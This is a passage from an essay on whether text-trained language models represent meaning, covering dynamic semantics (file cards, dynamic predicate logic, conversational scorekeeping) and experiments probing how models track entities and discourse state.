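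Existing experiments don't make this comparison. Williams describes one by Merullo and colleagues, who extracted the vector that takes a model from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding it to the activations for "China" could make the model answer "Beijing", though in 37% of cases it had no effect. The result suggests that models use relations between their vectors, but it doesn't show whether these relations represent facts about capitals or habits of writing. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues pushed activations away from a city's true coordinates, as read by a probe, and two models became much worse at naming the city's country. But the researchers didn't try moving the activations toward or away from the word statistics, so those statistics could still explain the result.

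Asking about pairs of places that never occur together in the training text isn't enough to test for a map. The experiment with the months shows that static embeddings can pass a version of this test, because two words that never occur together can still be related through the words they both occur with. The questions would have to require information that these shared contexts don't provide, such as which of two villages in the same district lies further east. Davis's question about distances is of this kind, provided that the training text doesn't already contain the answer.

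Barenholtz recommends looking at places whose location differs from what their names and the words around them suggest. French Guiana, for example, lies on the north coast of South America, but texts about it are full of French institutions, French names and the euro. A representation based only on the words that appear near its name should be pulled toward Europe, unlike one based on what people write about its location.

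Such a test can't check the text as a whole against the facts. If every text put French Guiana in Africa, a model trained on them couldn't discover the error, and neither could a person who had only read about the place. The test can separate the words that tend to appear near a given word from the statements people make with it. A defender of the objection may answer that statements are strings of words too, but that defence relies on the third premise again and no longer on word counts.

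A test of this kind could use a prompt that says in one sentence that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków, then asks which city foreign ambassadors should now live in. In the training text, "Poland" and "ambassador" still occur more often with Warsaw. If the model answers "Kraków", the sentence in the prompt has overridden an association built from millions of training sentences.

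## Sentence meaning as a change of discourse state

If a prompt says that Poland has moved its capital, this changes what it is right to say in the rest of the conversation. Linguists and philosophers have developed a family of theories since the 1970s in which the meaning of a sentence is a change of this kind. These theories bear on the input-function objection because, under them, understanding language includes tracking a state.

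In *Coreference and Modality*, Groenendijk, Stokhof and Veltman sum up the older view in the slogan "meaning equals truth conditions". On this view, to know what "Beth owns a dog" means is to know how things have to be for it to be true. They call the view static because it relates a sentence to the world and leaves out any change the sentence makes. *Dynamic semantics* instead identifies the meaning of a sentence with its *context change potential*, a function from the discourse state before the sentence to the discourse state after it. A *discourse state* is what a text has established so far.

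### What people take for granted

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker developed the basic account in the 1970s. The *common ground* of a conversation is what the participants take for granted and expect each other to take for granted. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion* explains, Stalnaker represents it as the set of possible worlds in which everything presupposed is true. When someone makes an assertion and the others accept it, its content joins the common ground, and the worlds in which it is false are removed from the set.

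Suppose that, for all two neighbours know, the world could be one of three kinds: Beth has no dog, she has one and feeds it, or she has one and doesn't feed it. "Beth owns a dog" leaves the last two kinds, and "She feeds it" then leaves only the second.

In Stalnaker's account, the meaning of a sentence is its ordinary truth conditions, and this change belongs to *pragmatics*, the study of how people use sentences to communicate. That works well for the Beth example, where it is clear who "she" is. It is less clear how to handle "A woman owns a dog. She feeds it," because "a woman" doesn't name anybody, so "she" can't simply refer to the same person again.

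### Two women and two dogs

According to *Arguing About Dynamic Meaning*, the linguist Lauri Karttunen proposed in the late 1960s that such phrases introduce a *discourse referent*, which later pronouns can pick up, and that the phrases need not refer to anything in the world. In the early 1980s, Hans Kamp and Irene Heim developed this idea into full theories, independently and almost simultaneously, according to Partee's *Irene Heim in the History of Formal Semantics* (2015). Both also built on Stalnaker's work.

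Heim compared the discourse state to a file. Zeevat, in *File Cards, Discourse Referents and the Objects of Belief*, traces the metaphor to historians, who keep a card for each topic with cross-references to other cards. For an indefinite phrase such as "a dog", the hearer opens a new card. For a definite one, such as "it" or "the dog", the hearer looks for an old card. After "A woman owns a dog", the file looks like this:

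- Card 1: is a woman; owns 2.
- Card 2: is a dog; belongs to 1.

"She feeds it" adds "feeds 2" to the first card and "is fed by 1" to the second.

In Kamp's *discourse representation theory*, the hearer builds something similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discourse Representation Theory* describes a mental representation that grows with every sentence and a *construction procedure* that specifies how to extend it. For the two sentences about the woman and her dog, the finished representation contains x and y, and the conditions that x is a woman, y is a dog, x owns y, and x feeds y.

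A file is true if one can match its cards with real individuals so that everything written on the cards holds. Suppose Anna owns Rex and feeds him, and Beth owns Fido and doesn't feed him. After the first sentence, the cards match either Anna and Rex or Beth and Fido. After the second, they match only Anna and Rex. One match is enough to make the file true, so "a woman" means "at least one woman" even though "at least one" isn't written on any card.

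Groenendijk and Stokhof (1991), in *Dynamic Predicate Logic*, arrive at the same pairs without a file. They took the idea from the theory of programming languages, where the meaning of a program can be a relation between the states of a machine before and after it runs. In their logic a state is an *assignment*, which gives an individual to every variable. The interpretation of a formula φ, written ⟦φ⟧, is a set of pairs ⟨g, h⟩, in which g is an assignment that goes in and h is one that can come out. The example needs these clauses:

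- ⟨g, h⟩ is in ⟦∃x φ⟧ if there is an assignment k that differs from g at most in what it gives to x, and ⟨k, h⟩ is in ⟦φ⟧.
- ⟨g, h⟩ is in ⟦φ ∧ ψ⟧ if there is an assignment k such that ⟨g, k⟩ is in ⟦φ⟧ and ⟨k, h⟩ is in ⟦ψ⟧.
- Simple formulas such as feeds(x, y) are *tests*. They let an assignment through unchanged if it satisfies them and block it if it doesn't.

With x for the woman and y for the dog, the text becomes

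∃x∃y [woman(x) ∧ dog(y) ∧ owns(x, y)] ∧ feeds(x, y).

If Anna, Beth, Rex and Fido are the only individuals, there are sixteen ways to assign one to x and one to y. For any input assignment, the two quantifiers produce all sixteen, and the tests for "woman", "dog" and "owns" remove all but Anna with Rex and Beth with Fido. The test for "feeds" then removes Beth with Fido, leaving Anna with Rex. A formula is true for a given input if it has at least one output, so the text is true.

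The same formula would not work in standard logic, because the x and y in "feeds(x, y)" are outside the brackets and so have no connection with the woman and the dog. A logician has to move "feeds(x, y)" inside, which turns the text into one long statement in which the first sentence is no longer a unit. Groenendijk and Stokhof can translate each sentence as it arrives. Order matters in their logic, as in English. If "She feeds it" comes first, it tests the input assignment, and so is about whoever was already under discussion.

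### "No woman" and "if a woman"

The same machinery explains why "No woman owns a dog. She feeds it" fails. As things stand with Anna and Beth, the first sentence is false, so nothing comes out of it. But the text would be just as bad if the first sentence were true. Suppose both women hand their dogs over to a shelter. "No woman owns a dog" is then true, and it translates as a negation:

- ⟨g, h⟩ is in ⟦¬φ⟧ if h is the same as g and no output of φ exists for that input.

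A negation is therefore also a test. It passes the input on unchanged, so x and y keep the values they had before. "She feeds it" could refer to a vet and her parrot if someone had just mentioned them, but at the start of a text the pronouns have nothing to refer to.

Most people understand "If a woman owns a dog, she feeds it" as a claim about every woman with a dog, though it contains "a" and no "every". In dynamic predicate logic, a conditional lets an assignment through if every output of the "if" part leads to at least one output of the rest. Here the "if" part has two outputs, Anna with Rex and Beth with Fido. The first passes the test for feeding and the second doesn't, so the conditional is false. The universal force comes from "if", and "a" keeps its earlier meaning.

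Groenendijk and Stokhof list exceptions to these rules. A speaker can follow "It is not true that John doesn't own a car" with "It is red", although the negation should block "it" from referring to the car. A speaker can also say "Every player chooses a pawn. He puts it on square one." Groenendijk and Stokhof suggest that richer versions of "not" and "every" could allow such pronouns, but they grant that this would not explain why the pronouns are acceptable in some contexts and not in others. So the rules for updating a discourse state are much less settled than the rules of Othello.

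### Ten marbles

An example from the linguist Barbara Partee makes it harder for a defender of truth conditions to treat discourse state as useful for pronouns but separate from meaning. "One of the ten marbles is not in the bag" and "Nine of the ten marbles are in the bag" are true in the same situations, but "It is probably under the sofa" sounds right only after the first.

If "one" and "nine" are exact counts, the two opening sentences are true in the same circumstances. After the "nine" sentence, a listener can do the subtraction and know which marble the speaker means, but "it" still can't refer to that marble. On a dynamic theory, the two sentences change the discourse state differently, because only "one of the ten marbles" introduces a discourse referent for the missing marble.

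Dynamic predicate logic has a simpler example of the same contrast. The formulas ∃x P(x) and ∃y P(y) have outputs for exactly the same inputs, so they have the same truth conditions. But only the first sets x to something that is P, and so provides a value for a later x.

Groenendijk and Stokhof hold that the marble sentences differ in meaning, in the ordinary, broad sense of the word. They report that many semanticists have instead called this a difference of *logical form*, a level of representation between the sentence and its meaning. They suspect that these semanticists had already assumed that meaning is only truth conditions, and so could not count the difference as one of meaning. Groenendijk and Stokhof think their own logic can handle such differences without the extra level.

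What semanticists call logical form is not form in Bender and Koller's sense, because a discourse referent for a marble is not among the marks on the page. An Othello position is not form in that sense either. Appealing to logical form therefore would not help a defender of the input-function objection.

### Functions of the input

In symbols, let c₀ be the discourse state before a text of two sentences, A and B. The state after the text is then

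c₂ = ⟦B⟧(⟦A⟧(c₀)).

In a dynamic theory of meaning, the state after a text is by definition a function of the text and the starting context. So the objection's first premise, that the input determines the state, is true once the starting context is given, and it is true because of what the sentences mean. If a state could not be semantic because it was such a function, dynamic semantics would have no semantic states to study.

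That removes one reason for dismissing a recovered state, but not every function of a text is semantic. The number of words so far is also a function of the text, and no one would call it part of the meaning. The meaning of a sentence is the function that leads from one discourse state to the next, not the state itself. For example, "She feeds it" leads to one state after "A woman owns a dog" and another after "A nurse keeps a parrot". A system could have memorized the right state for one text, so testing whether it has learned the function requires varying what comes before the sentence and checking whether the state changes accordingly.

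Bender and Koller have weak grounds for rejecting functions of this kind as meanings, since they take the meaning of a Java program to be such a function, and Groenendijk and Stokhof modelled their account of sentences on the semantics of programs. Pickel and Rabern (2022), in *Scorekeeping in a chess game*, give a semantics for chess notation in which the effect of an entry depends on the position reached so far.

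People who reject dynamic semantics face the same problem if they want to keep the objection. Most static theories accept *compositionality*, the principle that a sentence's meaning is a function of the meanings of its words and how they are combined. Someone who knows what the words in "Beth owns a dog" mean and how they are combined needs nothing more to work out the sentence's truth conditions. So once the meanings of words are fixed, a sentence's meaning is a function of its words and structure. By the objection's reasoning, a reader who worked out the meaning this way would only have processed form.

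Scholars disagree about which dynamic theories are compositional. According to Partee, Kamp argued that his theory was not straightforwardly compositional and shouldn't be. Groenendijk and Stokhof designed their logic to be compositional, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Discourse Representation Theory* deny that it is. The reply to the objection holds either way. Kamp's construction procedure takes the old representation and a new sentence and returns a new representation, so it is also a function, whether or not the sentence has a meaning of its own.

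### Filing without knowing what a dog is

An objector can reply that much of this work needs no semantics. Consider "A woman owns a blick. She feeds it." A hearer who doesn't know the word "blick" can still open a card, write "is a blick" on it, and find that card again on hearing "it". A program that looks only at grammar could do the same. What is written on the cards becomes true or false only when someone matches the cards with individuals, and that requires knowing what a blick is.

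This is a fair description of how the theories work. *Arguing About Dynamic Meaning* (2020) points out that Heim and Kamp both combine a dynamic component, which builds representations, with a static one, which gives their truth conditions. An objector can count the first component as syntax and reserve "semantics" for the second. Finding something like a file inside a network would then show that the network organizes a text well, but leave open whether anything in the network connects the cards with dogs.

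Groenendijk and Stokhof don't use a file, and their states consist of individuals such as Anna and Rex. But they can write down these states only because they assume a *model*, which in logic is a set of individuals together with an interpretation that specifies which are women, which are dogs, and who owns and feeds whom. Nobody gives a language model such an interpretation. If the interpretation applied "dog" to cats and "feeds" to brushing, every clause of the logic would stay the same, and every pronoun would have the same antecedent.

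Correct handling of pronouns is therefore little evidence that a system knows what "dog" means. It is better evidence that the system knows what "a", "no" and "if" mean, because the clauses for these words determine which pronouns can have an antecedent. In dynamic predicate logic, the clause for negation is the whole account of what "not" means. An objector who grants that a network has learned to apply such clauses therefore grants that it has some semantics, though not the part that connects words like "dog" to animals.

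Dynamic semantics leaves open how the other words get their meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Semantics* (2010) warns against concluding that the theory makes meaning internal just because information states are internal. So the theory can't show that a network trained on text has learned what "dog" means. An objector who wants to show that it hasn't must argue that text can't teach the meanings of such words. That is Bender and Koller's original thesis, and it needs its own defence, because the fact that discourse states are functions of the input doesn't support it.

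### Baseball and conversation

So far, the text and the starting context have been enough to determine the state, but in a real conversation they often aren't. The philosopher David Lewis explained why in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979) by comparing conversation with baseball.

In David Lewis's broad sense of "score", the score of a baseball game consists of seven numbers: the runs of each team, the half of the inning, the inning, and the current strikes, balls and outs. It starts at (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), and the rules specify how the players' behaviour changes it. A conversation also has a score, which includes what the speakers presuppose and which objects are most prominent. This score determines which remarks are acceptable, and each remark changes it.

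The two kinds of score differ when someone does something that the current score doesn't allow. A batter may walk to first base after four balls, which are bad pitches that he doesn't swing at. If he walks after three, there are still only three balls and he has broken the rules. In a conversation, someone might remark, out of the blue, "Even George Lakoff could win," which requires everyone to presuppose that Lakoff isn't a leading candidate. If no one protests, everyone presupposes this from then on, and the remark is acceptable after all. Lewis calls this *accommodation*. It explains why "All Fred's children are asleep, and Fred has children" sounds odd, since the first half has already made everyone presuppose that Fred has children.

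Accommodation is hard to write into a function from texts to states, because it depends on whether the listeners object, and Lewis admits that he hasn't specified its limits. The score can also change without anyone speaking. Lewis imagines talking to the reader in a room where a cat called Bruce is dashing about. "The cat is in the carton" is then about Bruce, and a transcript wouldn't show why. As Lewis goes on to talk about Albert, a cat who lives in New Zealand, "the cat" comes to mean Albert. Ball argues in *Lewisian Scorekeeping and the Future* that, on Lewis's view, the context of a remark can even depend on what happens after it.

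For a live conversation, premise 1 is false if the input is the transcript. Someone who reads only the words is in much the same position as the observer of the two coins. They can infer that there is a prominent cat, but not that it is Bruce. This limits what a system trained on text can know about a conversation, but the limit doesn't support the input-function objection, which dismisses states on the ground that the input determines them.

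Lewis also proposes defining conversational score as whatever the speakers' "mental scoreboards" register, because he thinks its rules are probably too incomplete to define it by themselves. A mental representation counts as a scoreboard if what it registers depends on the history of the conversation in the way the rules require of the score. On this proposal, something is a record of the conversation because it depends on earlier input in the right way, whereas the objection treats such dependence as a reason to discount it.

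### Leaving the change to pragmatics

Not everyone accepts that sentence meanings are changes of state. In *Do We Need Dynamic Semantics?*, the philosopher Karen Lewis argues that traditional semantics and pragmatics can explain the same phenomena, and explain them correctly. On such a view, a sentence expresses a proposition, which is true or false, and people change the context by reasoning about why a cooperative speaker would have said the sentence. In *Dynamic Semantics* (2019), she holds that both sides can use context change potentials and mainly disagree about whether these belong to semantics or pragmatics.

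A static theory still needs an account of "she". In a paper on pronouns and negation, Karen Lewis combines a pragmatic account of context change with the theory that such pronouns stand in for definite descriptions. "She feeds it" then means something like "The woman who owns a dog feeds the dog she owns."

Anna and Beth each own a dog, so this description doesn't pick out either of them. In dynamic predicate logic this isn't a problem, and the text is true because of Anna. That result is open to doubt, because if the speaker had been thinking of Beth, many listeners who found out would say that "She feeds it" was false. A static theorist can account for this judgment by using the speaker's intention to narrow the description to one woman.

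Heim herself moved in this direction. Partee recalls that the philosopher Terence Parsons presented a procedure for replacing pronouns with descriptions, and that Heim criticized it, convincingly in Partee's opinion. Some years after her dissertation, Heim adopted a somewhat similar theory. Many linguists still prefer her earlier theory or think both are necessary.

As Partee points out, a purely pragmatic account still has trouble explaining the marbles. Both opening sentences give the listener the same information, so reasoning about that information alone can't explain why only one of them allows "it". A static theorist could reply that the earlier sentence has to supply the words for the description, and that only one of the two mentions a marble that isn't in the bag. This is plausible, but pronoun use then depends on a rule about wording as well as on general reasoning about what speakers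 have in mind.

Even if the static side is right and tracking the discourse state belongs to pragmatics, the discourse state would not be linguistic form, because on the static account an assertion adds its content to the common ground. The neighbours who hear "Beth owns a dog" can't rule out the worlds in which she has no dog unless they know what the sentence means. An objector could still say that a system that tracks the discourse state isn't doing semantics in the narrow sense.

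## How far language models track discourse state

Researchers can test whether language models track discourse states, regardless of whether such tracking counts as semantics or pragmatics. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for discourse states in Google's T5 and Facebook's BART. (This is Belinda Li, not the Kenneth Li who led the Othello experiment.) Both models have an encoder, which computes a vector for each token in a text, and a decoder, which generates a continuation from those vectors.

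### Beakers and chests

The researchers trained the models further on two collections of text. Each text in Alchemy lists the contents of seven beakers of coloured liquid, then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. In TextWorld, a player explores the rooms of a text adventure. If the player takes a key from a chest that held nothing else, the chest is empty, although the text doesn't include this fact.

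Li, Nye and Andreas looked for an *information state*, an idea from dynamic semantics. Like Stalnaker's common ground, it is a set of possible situations, here those compatible with the text so far. They describe it with a list of simple statements, such as "the chest contains the key", and mark each one as true in all the situations, false in all of them, or unknown. In Alchemy, nothing is unknown, because the opening list and the instructions determine what every beaker contains. In TextWorld, premise 1 fails for some facts, such as what is in a room the player hasn't entered, so the text determines only what a reader can know.

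To test a statement about a beaker, the researchers used the encoder to turn the statement into a vector. They also averaged the vectors of the words that introduce the beaker, such as "the third beaker has 3 red". A linear probe then used the two vectors to predict whether the statement was true. The introductory words come before all the instructions, but the encoder processes text in both directions, so their vectors can reflect what happens to the beaker later.

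The table shows how often every statement about a beaker, or about a thing or pair of things in the adventure, was correct. The last two rows use no network.

| Source of the answer | Alchemy (%) | TextWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | 75.5 | 96.9 |
| T5 without the extra training | 74.1 | 94.3 |
| Network with only the extra training | 62.8 | 81.2 |
| Untrained network | 64.9 | 74.5 |
| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7 | 74.1 |
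| Guessing the most common final state | 32.4 | 81.8 |

So most of the advantage over the untrained network came from T5's original training on ordinary text. But the probe often failed to recover a whole situation. It got the states of all seven beakers right in 14.3% of cases and the complete state of the adventure right in 53.8%.

In Alchemy, the information about a beaker was in the words that introduced it, especially the colour word. Probes using the words for a different beaker did little better than guessing the most common final state. Each introduction therefore worked a little like one of Heim's file cards. In TextWorld, the information was more spread out, and probes using mentions of an unrelated object were only one to three percentage points less accurate.

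For the intervention, the researchers wrote two texts with the same opening list. The first text then described draining the first beaker, and the second described draining the second beaker. The researchers replaced the first text's vectors for the second beaker's introduction with those from the second text. If these vectors carry the beaker's current state, the decoder should now treat both beakers as empty, although neither text describes this. After the change, 75.4% of the instructions T5 wrote made sense with both beakers empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original texts.

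Li, Nye and Andreas present these results as an empirical response to Bender and Koller. They compare the recovered states to the simplest parts of discourse representation theory, because the models represent a set of entities and update the facts about them. They argue that, in this narrow sense, training on text produces models of meaning and not only of form. They acknowledge that their tests involve no interesting uses of words like "every".

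### Boxes that block shortcuts

In *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) examined which beakers the probe got right. In 62.7% of cases, the beaker's contents were the same as at the start. In another 24.9%, a beaker that had contained liquid ended up empty, which a reader can tell from an instruction like "Drain the fourth beaker" alone. The probe was right in 86.8% of these easy cases, but in only 3.1% of the others.

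The last figure may understate what the models could do, because the harder cases also require counting and knowing, for example, that red and green liquids make brown. Kim and Schuster leave open whether the models or the test were at fault. But their criticism limits what one can conclude from the intervention. It used beakers that an instruction had just drained, so it is good evidence that the models use the information that a beaker is empty, but not that they can combine several changes.

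Kim and Schuster therefore designed a new test with seven boxes. A text lists the contents of each box, then describes up to twelve operations that put objects in, take them out or move them, and the model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 2 contains". They blocked several shortcuts:

- The objects are random everyday nouns such as "book", "rock" and "brain", so it doesn't help to know that eggs usually end up in bowls.
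- No instruction simply empties a box, so a model can't ignore what came before.
- In one version, the worked examples in the prompt use different words from the test. The examples might move a car from Box 1 to Box 3, while the test asks about a furby in Container A.
- Another version includes instructions like "Move contents of Box 1 to Box 2", which don't name the objects.

They also compared the models with a program that picks at random from the objects mentioned alongside the box. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and two smaller Flan-T5 models failed to track changes, while GPT-3.5 tracked them to some extent. A version of T5 trained on the task could also track them, even with new objects or more operations.

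Kim and Schuster suspected that code had made the difference, because GPT-3.5's training data had included a lot of it. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) tested this in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* by comparing models with versions given extra training on code. The extra code clearly helped the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, but it made little difference to two other small models. Extra training on mathematics had no consistent benefit, although some of the mathematical collections were much smaller. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, was right about 64.9% of boxes that at least one operation had affected. The original 7-billion-parameter Llama was right about 98% of boxes that no operation had affected and only 4% of the rest.

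Here the objection's first premise holds, because the text and the rules determine what is in every box. GPT-3 predicted ordinary text very well but couldn't work out the contents, which counts against the second premise. Texts about boxes are a tiny part of what people write, so a model can predict most text well without learning to track what the boxes contain.

### Short stories and nonsense words

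By 2026, models far smaller than GPT-3 were doing well on an easier test. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, argue that the boxes task is more like executing a program than reading, so they used short stories instead. In such a story, a woman tidying a room might put a key into a basket, notice a photo there, move the key to a box and then move the photo to a bag. The researchers compared the probabilities a model assigned to two continuations, one in which she takes the key from the box and one in which she takes it from somewhere else.

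They also tested 48 people, who had up to 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. When people wrote the answer themselves, their accuracy fell from 87.2% for stories with one object to 65.0% for stories with three. When they chose between two answers, it fell from 89.0% to 76.0%. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference.

Among the 2023 Pythia models, accuracy on the continuations rose from 53.5% with 70 million parameters to 89.6% with 12 billion. The 410-million-parameter model was already about as accurate as people, and two models with about 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, made almost no mistakes.

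This doesn't mean that small models can do what GPT-3 couldn't. In the example stories, the last sentence that names an object also says where the character put it, so a model can answer by finding that sentence, without following the other objects. To list the contents of a box, a model has to find every object that went in and leave out those that came out again. The result also doesn't show that models can learn to track objects without code, since the smaller models' training data included some code.

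When Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the objects with nonsense words such as "kel" and "rint", or with unlikely objects such as a volcano or happiness, accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points. The models therefore weren't relying on familiar associations, such as keys often being kept in boxes.

A model still has to use what "put" and "move" do to an object's location, even though this result, which an objector could welcome, means that it can track a key without knowing what a key is. In these stories and in the boxes task, the meanings of the verbs determine how the state changes, as the rules do in Othello.

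Verbs don't always determine everything that changes. After "He emptied the glass", we know from the verb that the glass is empty, but not whether he drank what was in it. A reader would assume he did if the scene were a pub, but not if it were a kitchen sink. Given the verb's meaning, premise 1 holds for the glass but not for the drink. The tests with boxes and stories cover only changes that the verb determines, so success on them is no evidence that a model can infer where the drink went.

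### Keeping a file or searching the text

A model could answer a question about a box correctly by updating a file after every sentence, as in Heim's theory, or by searching the text once it receives the question. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looks for evidence of each method in the boxes task.

Tang and colleagues review earlier studies that worked out how models connect objects with boxes when nothing changes. Given the text "The apple is in Box 1, the peach is in Box 2. Box 2 contains the", the model represents "peach" and its box as the second pair in the list. At the end of the text, some attention heads use this position to find the object that goes with Box 2, and others copy its name. When Tang and colleagues transferred the position signal from a text with the objects in a different order, the model named the object at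 the transferred position. The model handles an instruction to put something into a box similarly, though partly through different attention heads.

If a model updated a file as it read, its activations at the end should show where every object is. Tang and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of Code Llama 13B at the last word before the answer, with one probe for each of 100 objects to predict which of the seven boxes held it, if any. For objects mentioned in the text, the probes were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. Probes that predicted only whether an object was in the box named in the question were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

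The model seems to gather the relevant parts of the text all at once when it is asked about a box. The researchers found no sign that it works through the operations in order from layer to layer, or that it stores updated contents at each instruction. In the cup game, a transformer could likewise wait to work out where the ball is until it is asked. For premise 2, even a fairly accurate model may therefore encode only the part of the state needed to predict the next word.

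Models can learn to combine changes when a task is harder to solve any other way. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to work out the order of objects after a series of swaps. Most of the models' computation resembled an *associative scan*, which combines neighbouring steps in pairs, then combines those pairs, and so on.

In the cup game, *a* swaps places 1 and 2, *b* swaps 2 and 3, and *c* swaps 1 and 3. One way to follow *a*, *c*, *b*, *a* is to combine the swaps in pairs. Together, *a* then *c* moves the object in place 1 to place 2, the one in 2 to 3, and the one in 3 to 1. The pair *b* then *a* happens to have the same effect. Combining the two pairs moves the object in place 1 to place 3. Eight swaps need only three rounds of pairing, so the method suits a network with few layers. Some models first used whether the number of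 swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then narrowed down the rest with a scan.

Tang and colleagues suspect that their own models didn't learn to do this because instructions about boxes name the objects. "Move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1" connects the apple with its new box, whereas a swap doesn't indicate which object is in either place.

### Errors that a reader would not make

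To leave out an object that an instruction has removed, the model has to suppress the object's name. Tang and colleagues found that Code Llama marks the object as removed but doesn't effectively tie this mark to a box. Probes could detect the mark at both the object's name and the box number. Erasing it at the object's name made the model name the object again, but erasing it at the box number had no effect, so the model wasn't using the information the probes found there.

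Kim and Schuster's design did not rule out this shortcut. Each object in their texts occurs only once, so suppressing its name everywhere gives the right answer. Tang and colleagues predicted three situations in which the shortcut would give the wrong answer and wrote 300 texts for each. The table shows how often the models wrongly left the object out.

| Situation | Code Llama 13B (%) | Llama 3.1 70B (%) |
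|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove it from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84 | 49 |
| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3, and the text says to remove the one in Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56 | 27 |
| The text says to remove the peach from Box 1 and then put it into Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62 | 1 |

When the researchers erased the mark in the best single layer, Code Llama named the missing object in 66% of its failures with the hat and 73% of those with the pills, but only 24% of those with the peach. With the peach, the model also has to get the order of the instructions right.

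The hat is the least convincing example, because the instruction doesn't fit the text, and a competent reader might also hesitate or decide that the writer meant Box 3. But nobody who understands English would think that removing one pill also removes the other, or that a peach is missing from the box it has just gone into.

Schuster and Linzen (2022), in *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity*, found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 make errors with negation. On most theories, "Michael baked a cake" introduces a discourse referent and "Michael didn't bake a cake" doesn't. The models passed a simple test of this difference, giving a relatively higher probability to "and it was the best thing at the picnic" after the first sentence than after the second. But they might only have learned that "it" after a negation rarely refers to a thing, as in "it's not a big deal".

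The researchers therefore used sentences with two nouns, such as "Mary found a shirt at the store but she didn't find a hat." The next sentence can be "The shirt is blue" but not "The hat is blue". They made four versions of each sentence by swapping the nouns and changing which half contained the negation. People chose the right continuation almost every time. GPT-3 usually did better than chance, but often failed on at least one of the four versions. For more than half the items, the smallest GPT-2 model preferred the same noun in all four versions, regardless of which one the sentence had introduced. GPT-3 did this for only 7% of items. When GPT-3 wrote its own continuations, about a fifth referred to something the sentence hadn't introduced. For example, given a sentence saying that Chris managed to knit a hat but failed to knit a bag, it wrote that the bag was not stuffed.

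Schuster and Linzen point out that the models also had trouble with abstract words like negation, so their problem wasn't only a lack of contact with the things words stand for. They thought more data alone was unlikely to solve it. But larger models did better in their own tests, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 date from 2019 and 2020, so those models' errors are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

The rule also has exceptions. After "I doubt that Carla got a pet rat", many people accepted "It is very noisy at night", apparently because they took the noise as a reason for the doubt. Readers need to know something about rats to make that connection, and a rule about the word "doubt" doesn't include that knowledge.

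Errors like these are good evidence that a particular model hasn't fully learned what "remove" or "not" means, but weak evidence that text can't teach those meanings, since the larger Llama model almost never lost track of the peach. Likewise, people's mistakes with the tidying stories don't show that they misunderstand "put". The models that Tang and colleagues examined date from 2023 and 2024 and answered without first writing out any steps. A model that writes down the contents of the boxes as it goes has less to work out at the end, and the researchers think this is partly why writing out steps helps.

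The error with the pills is also a problem for the input-function objection. When Code Llama leaves the second pill out of Box 3, its answer is still a function of the input, just as a correct answer would be, but it doesn't match what the text describes. An objector has to say what "Remove the pill from Box 0" means to explain the mismatch.

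## Whether the objection would also deny content to human perception

When a person looks at a box, light from the box reaches the eye, cells in the retina respond, and the brain, like a language model, has only these signals to work from. Philosophers call the stimulation at the sense organ *proximal* (near) and the thing in the environment that caused it *distal* (far away). If a state computed from an input could only be about that input, people would see only patterns of stimulation and never a box. The input-function objection therefore risks ruling out human perception of objects, which its defenders don't want to do.

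### The parity argument

This reply, the *parity argument*, has three premises:

- A perceiver's brain receives only stimulation at the sense organs.
- Its perceptual states are functions of that stimulation and of what evolution and earlier learning have built into the brain.
- Those states nevertheless represent things in the environment.

Therefore, a state can be a function of a system's input and still have content about something beyond the input.

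Perceptual states in the brain depend on sensory stimulation and the brain's existing condition, much as a language model's activations depend on its prompt and the weights it learned in training. Neurons are noisy, so the same stimulation may not always produce exactly the same state, but this chance variation isn't what connects perception to the objects perceived. An objector could deny that perceptual states represent the environment, and some philosophers have held that we are directly aware only of our own sensations. But the objection would then apply to people as well as language models.

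Several writers have made similar comparisons in reply to broader doubts about systems that have only text. The Google researcher Agüera y Arcas (2022) wrote in *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, "Neural activity is neural activity, whether it comes from eyes, fingertips, or text." He argued that concepts are patterns of correlation and generalization, which a suitable network can learn from any input.

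In *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, Gomes and Shyam (2024) write, "We have no 'immaculate', 'direct' access to the world either." They ask how the octopus's access to the islands differs in kind from human access to viruses and quarks, which scientists know largely through numbers and graphs on a screen. Their argument is more about knowledge than meaning.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) offers a thought experiment that is closer to next-token prediction. An implant called a sensorigraph records everything that millions of people perceive and do from birth. Engineers cut the recordings into short clips and train a network to predict the next clip. The network would learn how sights, sounds and movements go together, but it would have no more direct access to an object such as a coconut than a language model has. Coelho Mollo and Millière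 grant that the recordings contain far more information about the world than text does, but they regard this as a difference of degree.

People learn about coconuts from print, even though a printed sentence reaches the brain only through stimulation of the retina caused by marks on a page. An objector can answer that the objection concerns only linguistic form, and that stimulation of the retina isn't linguistic form, but still has to identify something else that the reader has and the model lacks.

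### One image, many scenes

A post one metre tall stands ten metres away. If s is the height of an object and d its distance, the angle it takes up at the eye is

θ = 2 arctan(s / 2d),

which is about 5.7° here. A two-metre post at twenty metres takes up the same angle, because doubling both s and d leaves the fraction unchanged. Each post casts an image about 1.7 mm tall on the retina. Vision scientists call the task of working back from the image to the scene the *inverse problem*.

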